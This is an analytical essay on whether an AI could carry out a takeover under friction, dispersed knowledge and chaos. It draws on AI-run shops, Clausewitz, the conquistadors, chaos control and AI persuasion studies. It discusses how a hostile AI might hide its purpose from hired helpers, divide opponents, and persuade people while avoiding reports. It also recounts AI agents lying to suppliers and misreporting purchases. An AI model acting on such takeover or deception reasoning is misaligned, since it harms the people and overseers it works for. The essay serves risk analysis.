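*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café's AI manager set up the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and advertised for staff. It did worse at everyday decisions. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how the AI ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm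 Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) describes a delivery that the AI scheduled for 5 a.m. on a Sunday. Anyone who worked there could have warned it that the café would be locked and the driver had no key.

Other mistakes came from poor memory. The café's AI ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that its earlier orders no longer fitted into the text it could process at one time. In San Francisco, the AI wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that one employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but the AI recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its own records.

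Better record-keeping and newer models should reduce such errors. After Andon Labs replaced the café's Google model with one from OpenAI, the AI began to check stock down to the individual box. But when Nextgov/FCW's reporter visited, it had not ordered any cinnamon buns, and most of the menu was unavailable.

Both businesses have lost money. The San Francisco shop had spent $40,000 of its $100,000 by September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The café made fewer than ten sales on most days in November, and running the AI often cost as much as the café took in, or more (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*). The individual mistakes are better evidence of missing local knowledge than these losses, because no human manager ran the same businesses for comparison and many cafés run by people also fail.

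### Ways to get the missing knowledge

Polanyi's observation once looked like a serious obstacle to automation, because programmers had to write down the rules a machine would follow. Machine learning partly removes this obstacle, since a neural network can learn to recognise faces from labelled photographs even though nobody can state the rules. But it needs examples. The internet has many photographs of faces but probably no recording of how the technicians at a particular power station restart a faulty pump, and even a video would not show how hard they push.

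Sensors can supply some of the missing local knowledge. *Startup helps retailers track their products in real-time* (Winn, 2026) describes a system that uses radio tags to precisely locate items in a shop. But an AI also has to interpret what its sensors record. The AI in the San Francisco shop repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster in photographs of the floor and asked a clerk to remove it.

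Hiring someone who already has the skill is often quicker. The Stockholm AI passed over applicants with PhDs and chose a barista with four years' experience. He later pointed out that sandwiches made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, and the AI agreed to end the practice. A clerk in San Francisco described the job as "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist.

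Hired or persuaded people would be less useful to an AI with a secret plan. If they know the purpose of their work, they can point out mistakes, but they can also report the plan. Hiding the purpose makes them less likely to report it, but then they cannot easily tell which of the AI's instructions will fail. The people defending a power station can simply ask its technicians for advice, with or without an AI of their own.

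Robots would reduce the need for human hands, although IntuitionLabs notes that language models do much worse than people on Butter-Bench, a test of robot tasks. If one robot mastered a skill, its developers could copy the skill to every robot of the same design, whereas each human apprentice has to learn it separately.

### Many copies on the spot

An AI that put a copy of itself in every workplace, instead of planning everything centrally, could also avoid overload. When about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to a single Andon Labs agent, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them. It then ordered everything the night before the event.

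But copies can share the same weaknesses. Anthropic gave its AI shopkeeper an AI chief executive to enforce discipline, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the two agents shared weaknesses because they ran on the same model. An agent that only designed and ordered custom merchandise was more successful, partly, Anthropic thinks, because its role was clearly separate.

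Teams of agents can also neglect problems that a single agent would deal with. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had agents write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, but they could not meet both. Sometimes one agent did the whole job, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight others, all using the same model.

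With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so more capable models are not always worse in teams.

In transcripts of their work, agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as another agent's job, which may explain the result. This does not mean the teams were simply less competent, because a program that treated fewer patients also saved more money. But an agent that ignores problems outside its assignment wastes some of the local knowledge it was there to use.

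Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and for one agent to take charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the work. Teams organised like this made about the same trade-off as a single agent. A hostile AI could organise its copies in a similar way, but it would have to decide how much discretion to give the copy on the spot, as armies do with their commanders.

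### What stays slow

Adding copies of an AI does not speed up a series of physical trials if each trial depends on the result of the one before. If a factory process takes two weeks to test and needs twenty rounds of adjustment, the work takes forty weeks. A good simulation could reduce the number of rounds, but someone would still have to check it against the real factory.

Apprenticeship takes time partly because learners need to see rare faults. At a power station with one serious breakdown a year, a newcomer would see only five in five years. An AI that monitored a thousand power stations would see far more, although it could still miss the peculiarities of each site.

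An AI also has to learn whom to trust. During Project Vend, an employee convinced the AI shopkeeper, without any evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted on a name for the chief executive agent. The AI ended up announcing that a human employee was the new chief executive. Lichtenberg reports that a later Andon Labs agent rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead, so AI systems may be getting harder to fool.

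Earning trust may take longer, because people decide whom to trust partly by past dealings. Daily Sabah reports that an AI agent in a simulated vending business promised customers refunds that it never paid, and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. An AI that needed the same suppliers for years would risk losing them if they discovered it had lied to them.

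## What does military history show about planning and improvising?

War is a harder test of a planner than running a shop or an economy, because the enemy is trying to make the plan fail. The most influential account of why military plans go wrong is *On War*, which the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz left unfinished when he died in 1831. Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the accidents, errors and delays that make war as fought differ from war as planned. He compared it to the experience of a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a journey in four or five hours, but finds no fresh horses, bad roads and a dark night, and is glad to arrive at all.

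An army suffers from this more than a traveller does because it consists of many individuals, and even the least important of them can cause a delay. Orders and reports get garbled as they pass through the ranks. The enemy also reacts. Clausewitz compared war to a wrestling match, in which each wrestler gets into positions he could not hold without the other pushing against him.

### A pendulum and three magnets

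*Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (Beyerchen, 1992) argues that Clausewitz understood war as what scientists now call a nonlinear system. In a linear system, doubling the cause doubles the effect, and analysts can study the parts separately and add up the results. Neither is true of war. Clausewitz noted, for example, that the effect of a victory grows faster than the size of the beaten army. The losers abandon weapons and desert, which lowers morale and leads to more desertion.

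Clausewitz wrote that a theory of war has to balance popular passion, chance and government policy, like an object suspended between three magnets. Beyerchen points out that a real pendulum released over three magnets follows a long, intricate path that nobody can reproduce, because immeasurably small differences at the start change it. He concludes that no theory lets anyone skip ahead of the actual course of a war, which amounts to saying that war is computationally irreducible.

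This reading of Clausewitz is persuasive, but a resemblance between war and a pendulum proves nothing about war. *War Is the Storm* (2022), which places complexity at the core of Clausewitz's theory, is open to the same objection. The comparison also allows some prediction, since anyone can foresee that the pendulum will eventually stop.

Beyerchen's account of the sources of chance, which draws on the mathematician Henri Poincaré, is more useful. It distinguishes three sources. Some chance comes from large numbers of small causes, such as breakdowns among thousands of lorries, and a planner can handle it with statistics. Some comes from a tiny cause with a huge effect, as when Union soldiers in the American Civil War found a copy of the Confederate army's orders wrapped around three cigars in September 1862. Other events look like chance only because planners have treated connected things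 as separate, as when a general ignores politics and an ally unexpectedly leaves the war. A more intelligent planner could remove much of this last kind of surprise, but could not have foreseen the discovery of the Confederate orders.

### What Moltke planned and what he left open

Helmuth von Moltke directed Prussia's victories over Denmark, Austria and France between 1864 and 1871. According to *Moltke on the Art of War*, he did more than anyone to bring Clausewitz's ideas into Prussian military theory. He wrote in 1871 that "no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first contact" with the enemy's main force, because the result of a battle changes the situation so much that nobody can foresee what comes after it. The popular version listed on the quotation site WIST, "No plan survives contact with the enemy", is stronger than what he wrote.

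Moltke was also one of the most thorough planners of his century. In 1870 his staff's railway timetables brought more than 400,000 men to the French frontier in under three weeks. He could plan the rail movements in detail because trains run to a timetable, but he planned the fighting in much less detail because the enemy would try to outwit him.

### Does technology remove friction?

In the 1990s some American officers and analysts predicted that sensors and computers would let commanders see everything on a battlefield. Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, tested this idea against the 1991 Gulf War, in which the United States and its allies had far better technology than Iraq. He found that friction hampered the winners about as much as it had the Germans when they conquered France in 1940.

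Watts concluded that technology is unlikely to eliminate friction. But both of the armies he compared won in about six weeks, so friction does not prevent a quick and lopsided victory. Friction matters when one side suffers more from it than the other. Watts suggests this when he proposes that a technical advantage works by giving its owner more options or the opponent fewer.

Friction can also shift from one part of a war to another. Watts thought that its most troubling form in America's recent wars was the difficulty of turning military success into lasting political results. US forces removed Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq within weeks in 2003, but more than a year later it was far from clear that they would achieve the stable country they wanted. Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, similarly argues that new sensors, networks and autonomous systems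 reduce some kinds of friction, make others worse and may add new ones. An AI that won the fighting would still have to turn its victory into lasting political control to complete a takeover.

### Mission command and faster decisions

The Prussian army dealt with friction by letting the officer on the spot decide, which also addressed the problem of dispersed knowledge. English-speaking armies call this approach mission command. An order states the aim and the reason for it but leaves the method to the recipient. A commander might tell an officer to keep the enemy from crossing a river until nightfall so that the main army can escape. If the officer arrives after the enemy has crossed at one place, an order to defend a particular bridge would be useless, but the officer still knows what to try to achieve.

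Initiative can also spoil a good plan. In August 1870 a Prussian general attacked French troops on the heights at Spicheren without orders. He believed he faced only a rearguard, but it was most of an army corps. Other Prussian commanders heard the guns and marched to help, and the French withdrew, but the Prussians lost more men than the French. The attack also upset Moltke's plan to trap the French in a larger battle. Mission command therefore depends on officers who share the same aims and training and can guess what their neighbours will do. Copies of one AI might be unusually good at coordinating this way, though they could also all make the same mistake.

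The American fighter pilot John Boyd proposed a different remedy, which was to decide faster than the enemy. He described fighting as a cycle in which each side observes, orients (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. Boyd drew on air combat in the Korean War, where the American F-86 did well against the Soviet-built MiG-15 even though the MiG could climb better. He thought this was because the American pilot had a better view and could switch from one manoeuvre to another more quickly.

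Suppose one army needs six hours to act on what it observes and its opponent needs 24. By the time the slower army acts, the faster one has acted four times, so the slower army is responding to a situation that no longer exists. The faster army also needs less foresight, because it has to predict only six hours ahead.

An AI could make the deciding part of the cycle almost instant, but the gain is small when acting takes much longer than deciding. If it takes three days to move a division and one hour to decide where to send it, removing that hour shortens the cycle by just over 1 per cent. The gain is much larger in cyberattacks or air defence, where little has to move. Deciding faster also doesn't help someone who has misunderstood the situation, which is why Boyd considered orientation the most important step.

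### How Cortés took Tenochtitlán

The Spanish conquest of Mexico shows how far an opportunist can get with very little foresight. Hernán Cortés defied his superiors and landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He wanted to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people, and he knew very little about it.

That September he marched into Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades, and its warriors fought him. Then the Tlaxcalans decided that the Spaniards could help them against the Aztecs. They went on to provide tens of thousands of experienced soldiers, food, shelter and knowledge of the country, as the archaeologist David Carballo recounts in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021). Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, as the guest of a wary emperor, then took him hostage and tried to rule through him.

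In 1520 a Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's landed on the coast to arrest him. He left 200 men in the capital, Tenochtitlán, defeated the newcomers in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. But the Aztecs had begun to rebel while he was away. Soon after he returned, they besieged him in the palace, and he had to fight his way out by night with heavy losses.

The Tlaxcalans could have killed Cortés, but they took him in. Smallpox, which the invaders had brought, was spreading through the country. Some cities joined the revolt against the Aztecs, some stayed loyal and others changed sides. By the final assault in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies.

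Even then, much of the outcome was beyond his control. In late June the defenders captured 68 Spaniards in one battle and executed them on top of the main temple, and tens of thousands of his allies went home. They returned in July as the defenders fell back, and the city surrendered on 13 August. The historian Matthew Restall, who describes these events in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021), estimates that Spaniards made up less than 1 per cent of the attackers.

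No plan drawn up in April 1519 could have included these events. The army sent to arrest Cortés ended up reinforcing him, and people who had at first fought him later saved him. He kept the same aim throughout but repeatedly changed his method.

### What the conquistadors show about AI

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses these three men's conquests to argue that an AI would not need godlike powers to take over the world. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He captured the Inca emperor in an ambush, gave orders through him and later ruled through puppets. Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards had better technology, though not overwhelmingly better, and also had an advantage in diplomacy and strategy because they had more experience of conquering unfamiliar societies.

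In a talk later that year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as persuading people to obey. The conqueror starts small, and each victory brings allies for the next fight. A planner like this needs to see only far enough ahead to win the next fight.

Kokotajlo also credits the conquerors with long-term plans that worked. His best example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who helped the Portuguese king plan in 1506 to seize the main ports of the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo says Afonso had done so by 1513, which is too generous, because Afonso's attack on Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, failed that year. Afonso kept the same general aim for years but improvised much of how he pursued it. He took Goa, his most important conquest, after a local ally suggested it while Afonso was preparing to sail elsewhere.

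Critics objected that the conquests were mostly due to European diseases, to which the people of the Americas had no immunity. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, and that even if it had reduced the Aztecs' and Incas' strength by 90 per cent, they would still have greatly outnumbered the Spaniards. The critic Matthew Barnett answered that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls by much more than 90 per cent. Both arguments use a figure that is too high for 1521, since most of the population loss in Mexico came over the following century. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three histories.

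Restall's figures are a more serious problem for the argument. If more than 99 per cent of the attackers were not Spanish, the fall of Tenochtitlán was largely a war among Mexicans, and the idea of a tiny force defeating an empire comes partly from the conquistadors' self-promotion. Restall also dates the end of the invasion wars to 1547, so Spanish control came slowly. This weakens the case that a small force had great military power, but it supports Kokotajlo's view that a small group can end up in control by exploiting other people's conflicts.

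### The expeditions that failed

People remember Cortés and Pizarro because they won, and studying only winners makes boldness look wiser than it is. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force that tried to arrest Cortés, set out in 1527 to conquer the northern coast of the Gulf of Mexico. His pilot landed him in Florida, believing they were at most 45 miles from their destination, but they were 1,500 miles away by land, according to The American Scholar's *A Long Walk in the New World*. Only four of his 600 men survived, according to Not Even Past's *Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca*.

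Hernando de Soto served with Pizarro in Peru and, American Heritage reports, came home one of the richest men in Spain. He spent his fortune on what History News Network calls the largest and best-equipped army yet raised for the New World. He led it through what is now the southeastern United States and died beside the Mississippi without gaining the territory he wanted to govern. De Soto had the same technology as Pizarro and had seen his methods firsthand, so those advantages alone cannot explain Pizarro's success.

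When asked about failures, Kokotajlo estimated that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved or died in other ways, and said that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did too. Two successes against six to twelve failures would be a success rate of 14 to 25 per cent. The comparison is rough, because most of the failed expeditions found no empire to capture. But even a one-in-seven chance of success would be alarming if success meant control of humanity's future.

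### A thousand targets in a day

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, showed that AI can speed up military decisions. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If a team of analysts needed an hour to check each target, 42 teams would have to work around the clock to keep up.

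On the first day of the war, two missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that old satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI were to blame. Newsweek adds that people had ignored warnings. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) says the basic problem was that the site had changed and nobody had adequately updated the intelligence record.

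Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said a human makes the final decision.

*The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (Mabourakh, 2026) reported in July that the inquiry was complete, but the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, so the public cannot yet settle the matter. A slower process that relied on the same record might have hit the same building, though working more slowly gives people more time to notice that a record is out of date. If 1 per cent of target records are wrong, a force that strikes 20 targets a day makes one such mistake every five days on average, and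 a force that strikes 1,000 makes ten a day.

Minab fits the argument that technology moves friction. Maven sped up the selection of targets, but somebody still had to check what was on the ground. Minab also fits Boyd's emphasis on orientation, since an army that acts quickly on outdated information just makes its mistakes sooner. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), the US command responsible for the region responded by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence.

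### Foresight, speed or resources?

Long-range foresight has a poor record in war. Hammes (2016), in *The Future of Conflict*, observes that for centuries leaders have started wars they "knew" would be short and decisive, and have suffered for the mistake. Moving fast has worked better, but mainly in single campaigns. Germany's fast-moving army, with its tradition of mission command, beat France in six weeks in 1940. It then lost a long war to countries that could produce far more tanks, aircraft and fuel.

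A simple model shows why numbers matter so much and how a small force can sometimes overcome them. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester considered two forces in which everyone can shoot at everyone on the other side. He found that the strength of each force is

quality × (number of fighters)²

where quality is how quickly one fighter can put enemies out of action. Take 1,000 fighters who are each four times as effective as their opponents. Their strength is 4 million, so they lose to 3,000 opponents who fight together, with a strength of 9 million. But if the opponents fight in three separate groups of 1,000, each group has a strength of only 1 million. The smaller force can defeat them one after another and still have 500 fighters left.

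Real battles are messier than the formula, which fits hand-to-hand fighting poorly because only the front ranks can reach each other. Still, it helps explain why a weak attacker gains so much from keeping its opponents divided. A few weeks of foresight may be enough for that, if the attacker can recognise an opportunity and act before its opponents unite.

An AI attempting a takeover would probably start, like Cortés, with too few resources to win alone. Kokotajlo suggests picturing a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers end up as the real rulers. The Tlaxcalans' experience is a warning to anyone tempted by such help. They joined the Spaniards for sensible reasons and kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, but they had judged their new ally by how earlier powers had behaved. Carballo explains that powerful Mexican states usually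 taxed the peoples they dominated and left their politics and religion alone, while Spain was beginning to impose direct rule.

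## Can control take the place of prediction?

Cortés dealt with surprises by changing course after each one. Engineers do something similar with feedback control, in which they repeatedly measure a system's state and correct it. Someone balancing a broom on one palm cannot predict which way it will lean in ten seconds, but can see which way it is leaning now and move the hand under it. The same approach works on some chaotic systems, and the corrections can be tiny because a small push grows just as a small error does.

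### Steering a chaotic rule

The logistic map, a simple model of an animal population, is one of the easiest chaotic systems to steer. Let x be this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one. Next year's value is

r × x × (1 − x)

where r depends on how fast the animals breed. With r at 3.9, the population jumps around chaotically. One value, about 0.744, would repeat itself forever if the population ever hit it exactly. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, and here it is unstable. A small gap between the population and the fixed point grows 1.9-fold each year and changes direction, so a population that is slightly too high one year is further below the fixed point the next.

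Suppose a forecaster measures the population as exactly at the fixed point when it is really 0.001 higher. The forecaster then predicts 0.744 for every future year. The error is only 0.025 after five years, but after nine the population is 0.39 and the forecast is useless.

A gamekeeper who notices the gap of 0.001 can remove it by putting out a little more food for one year. Without the extra food, the population would be 0.0019 below the fixed point next year. Near the fixed point, raising r by 1 would raise next year's value by x(1 − x), or about 0.19, so the keeper needs to raise r by 0.0019/0.19, or about 0.01. This changes r by a quarter of a per cent and removes more than 99 per cent of the gap.

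The keeper's measurements do not have to be perfect. If they are wrong by up to 0.001 every year, each correction will be slightly wrong too, and the population will stray by up to about 0.002. But the next correction removes that error before it can grow. The keeper can therefore hold the population near 0.744 indefinitely, using the same instruments that let the forecaster predict less than nine years ahead.

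This would not work with a long delay. If food took nine years to affect breeding, the keeper would have to predict the population nine years ahead to know how much to put out, and could do no better than the forecaster. A controller still has to predict, but only over the time it takes to react.

### The method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke

Three researchers at the University of Maryland, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, turned this idea into a general method in *Controlling Chaos* (1990). A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable repeating cycles. Left alone, the system comes close to each cycle from time to time and then moves away. The controller chooses the cycle that gives the best performance, waits until the system comes near it, and then makes small adjustments to keep the system there.

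In systems with more than one variable, the motion near a cycle often resembles that of a ball on a saddle, which rolls towards the middle along one line and away from it along another. The controller only has to push the system onto the line that leads inwards, and the system's own motion then carries it towards the cycle. The controller doesn't need the system's equations, because a record of past measurements is enough to find the cycles and learn how they respond to a push.

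The drawback is that control may take a long time to begin. If the gamekeeper can change r by only 0.01, the population first has to come within 0.001 of the fixed point by itself. If it visited all values between 0 and 1 equally often, this would happen about once in 500 years. For simple rules like this one, halving the largest permitted push doubles the average wait (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000, *The control of chaos*). Well-chosen pushes during the wait can shorten it by orders of magnitude. Random disturbances can also knock the system out of its cycle, and the controller then has to wait for it to return.

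Ott and colleagues point out that chaos can be an advantage, because small pushes can switch a chaotic system between very different kinds of behaviour but barely alter a steady one. Boccaletti and colleagues list successful experiments on a vibrating metal ribbon, lasers, chemical reactions and a rabbit's heart. But in 2000 they still considered the control of patterns spread over space, as in turbulent flow, an open question. The Transmitter, discussing whether doctors could steer a chaotic brain, calls chaotic systems "exceedingly hard to control". That is too pessimistic about the metal ribbon but may be right about a brain. A society also has far more interacting parts than the systems in these experiments.

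### A spacecraft, a plasma and the weather

NASA launched the spacecraft ISEE-3 in 1978 to a region between the Earth and the Sun where their combined gravity lets a spacecraft keep pace with the Earth. Motion there is unstable, so a slight change of speed can greatly alter a spacecraft's path. According to daviddarling.info's *International Cometary Explorer*, ISEE-3 had very little fuel left in June 1982, when controllers began a series of 15 small burns to send it towards a comet. The article describes it as the first spacecraft steered by chaotic control. HyperPhysics' *Comet Giacobini-Zinner* gives a total of 37 manoeuvres and five passes of the Moon, one within 120 km of the surface. In 1985 ISEE-3 became the first spacecraft to fly past a comet.

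This success depended on very good prediction. The controllers knew the equations of gravity, and no opponent was trying to stop them. eoPortal's *ISEE-3* reports that manoeuvres in 1986 set the craft on course to pass the Moon on 10 August 2014, 28 years later. Instability let the controllers steer with less force only because they could calculate where each burn would lead.

Fusion researchers rely more on speed. A tokamak uses magnets to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their nuclei. A plasma that starts to drift can hit the wall within milliseconds, so a computer measures its position and adjusts the magnets thousands of times a second. In 2022 researchers at Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used a neural network for this job. It controlled 19 magnetic coils and updated its commands 10,000 times a second. A controller this fast can keep a plasma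 in place without predicting what the plasma would do a second later.

Researchers have also steered simulated weather. In 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun used Lorenz's three equations for a heated fluid, in which the circulation reverses direction at irregular intervals. They treated one run of the equations as the real world, measured it imperfectly and gave it a small push whenever they forecast a reversal. This kept the circulation turning the same way. Forecasting further ahead let them use smaller pushes, of less than 3 per cent of the typical measurement error.

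The real atmosphere is much harder to push. In the early 2000s the meteorologist Ross Hoffman and his colleagues calculated changes that would make a simulated Hurricane Iniki miss the Hawaiian island of Kauai, which the real storm hit in 1992. Most of the temperature changes were a fraction of a degree, but they covered a large area. Warming a layer of air one kilometre deep over a million square kilometres by a tenth of a degree takes more energy than a one-gigawatt power station produces in three years.

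People who discuss such schemes often quote the mathematician John von Neumann as saying we will predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. The remark seems to come from the physicist Freeman Dyson's book *Infinite in All Directions* (1988), which recalls a talk von Neumann gave at Princeton in about 1950. Von Neumann hoped computers would find the places where small disturbances grow, and aircraft could release smoke there to steer the weather. Dyson was writing almost forty years later, so the exact wording may be Dyson's.

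Dyson told the story as an example of a failed dream. He thought that chaotic motion was generally neither predictable nor controllable, because a small disturbance would only turn it into another chaotic motion. Two years later, Ott and colleagues showed that he was wrong about simple chaotic systems, though he has so far been right about the weather.

### Branwen's reply to the pinball argument

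Heninger calculated that nobody can predict more than about twelve bounces of a pinball, and inferred that there is a ceiling on skill at the game. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that experts score highly by keeping the ball out of the chaotic parts of the table. They catch it on a flipper, hold it still and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. Branwen claims that the best players can play until they tire. They never have to predict twelve bounces, because they regain control of the ball after every shot.

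Branwen also argues that speed, quality of prediction and force can substitute for one another. Suppose an error doubles every second and a controller can measure position to within a millimetre. If it acts every second, it has to correct errors of about two millimetres. If it acts every ten seconds, the error grows to about a metre. To keep corrections to two millimetres at the slower pace, it would have to measure about 500 times more precisely, so a faster controller can be weaker and simpler.

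One of Branwen's examples is a robot that wins at rock–paper–scissors by seeing its opponent's hand take shape and responding before a human would notice. The robot doesn't need a theory of its opponent's mind, and it wins even if the opponent chooses moves at random. Branwen adds that anyone who badly needed a high pinball score would cheat, perhaps by moving the ball with a magnet or by opening the machine and changing the score.

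This is a convincing reply to the claim that unpredictability alone sets a low limit on skill. But a pinball machine has flippers because its designers wanted players to be able to regain control of the ball. A planner trying to overthrow a government may have no tool as reliable, and may lose control for months after one bad move.

### When a distant forecast is worth less

Branwen cites the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen, who in 2021 studied the value of long-range forecasts. In their model, a decision-maker tries to keep up with changing conditions but loses something by changing course. They found that short-range forecasts can be much more valuable than long-range ones, even when that loss is large and the decision-maker cares a lot about the distant future. This is because a decision-maker who can adjust later will have better forecasts by then.

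A café that orders milk every day only needs to know roughly how much it will sell tomorrow. A company building a dam needs to know about rainfall decades ahead, because it cannot move the dam afterwards. Some parts of a takeover would be like ordering milk, because an AI could acquire computers or recruit helpers a few at a time and stop if the results were bad. An open attack is more like building the dam, because the AI could not take it back and would have to judge beforehand how its opponents would respond.

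Some long-range decisions also need only a very general forecast. Branwen notes that a government unable to steer hurricanes could still reduce their damage by ending subsidies for seaside homes decades in advance. It would need to know that hurricanes will come, but not when or where.

### What a controller needs

A controller needs timely measurements, a lever whose effects it roughly understands, a short delay and enough force. These conditions vary greatly from one system to another:

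| System | Measurement | Lever | Delay | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokamak plasma | Sensors in the machine | Magnets | Under a millisecond | Enough |
| Hurricane | Satellites and aircraft | None that works | Hours or more | Far too little |
| One person in a chat | What the person writes | Arguments | Seconds | Modest, and it fades |
| A government | Partial, because much is secret | Influence over officials | Days to months | Depends on the officials |

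If the controller is too slow, it can sometimes calculate its pushes in advance. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) developed a version of the Maryland method that calculates each push one or more cycles before applying it. Measurement errors grow during the delay, so it can last only roughly as long as the prediction horizon. Armies that use mission command shorten the delay instead, by letting the officer on the spot correct the plan.

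### Can an AI steer people by talking to them?

Persuasion is the means of control that a confined AI is most likely to have, and AI is now better at it than expert humans, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Even after practising against the AI, the debaters trailed it by 4.1 points.

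The AI's advantage came largely from its speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI seems to have won by supplying more arguments, so these results are not evidence that it could predict an individual's reactions, as the boxed AI would have to. They fit Branwen's point that speed can make up for limited prediction.

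When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9. If it faded at a steady rate, it halved about every three and a half months, so an AI would have to keep talking to people to maintain their change of opinion. The AI also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

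To persuade people, an AI also has to get them into the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Others had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

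The covert chatbot had to wait for users to raise the subject, much as the gamekeeper had to wait for the population to come near the fixed point. Part of the difference may therefore come from the covert chatbot having fewer chances to argue, rather than from secrecy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users to have an openly persuasive conversation. Still, a shift of 1 point could decide a very close election if the chatbot pushed everyone towards the same candidate.

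Political campaigns have had trouble getting people to listen. One campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections reported that only 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbots (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli, 2026). At that rate, texting a million people would bring 17,000 replies. Even if every reply led to a conversation as effective as the open one in the eight-week experiment, only about 3,600 people would change their minds.

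Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence campaigns that used ChatGPT. None of the five campaigns it describes reached much of an audience, and many such operations have had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. The report is weaker evidence, because a company can report only the campaigns it has caught.

### Why people can resist repeated correction

A controller has to keep measuring and acting, and people may notice. If each contact has a 1 per cent chance of making someone suspicious enough to report it, the chance of at least one report in 100 contacts is 63 per cent. With fewer contacts, the controller has to push harder in each one, which can also arouse suspicion. Unlike a plasma controlled by magnets, people who learn that someone is steering them can stop listening or resist.

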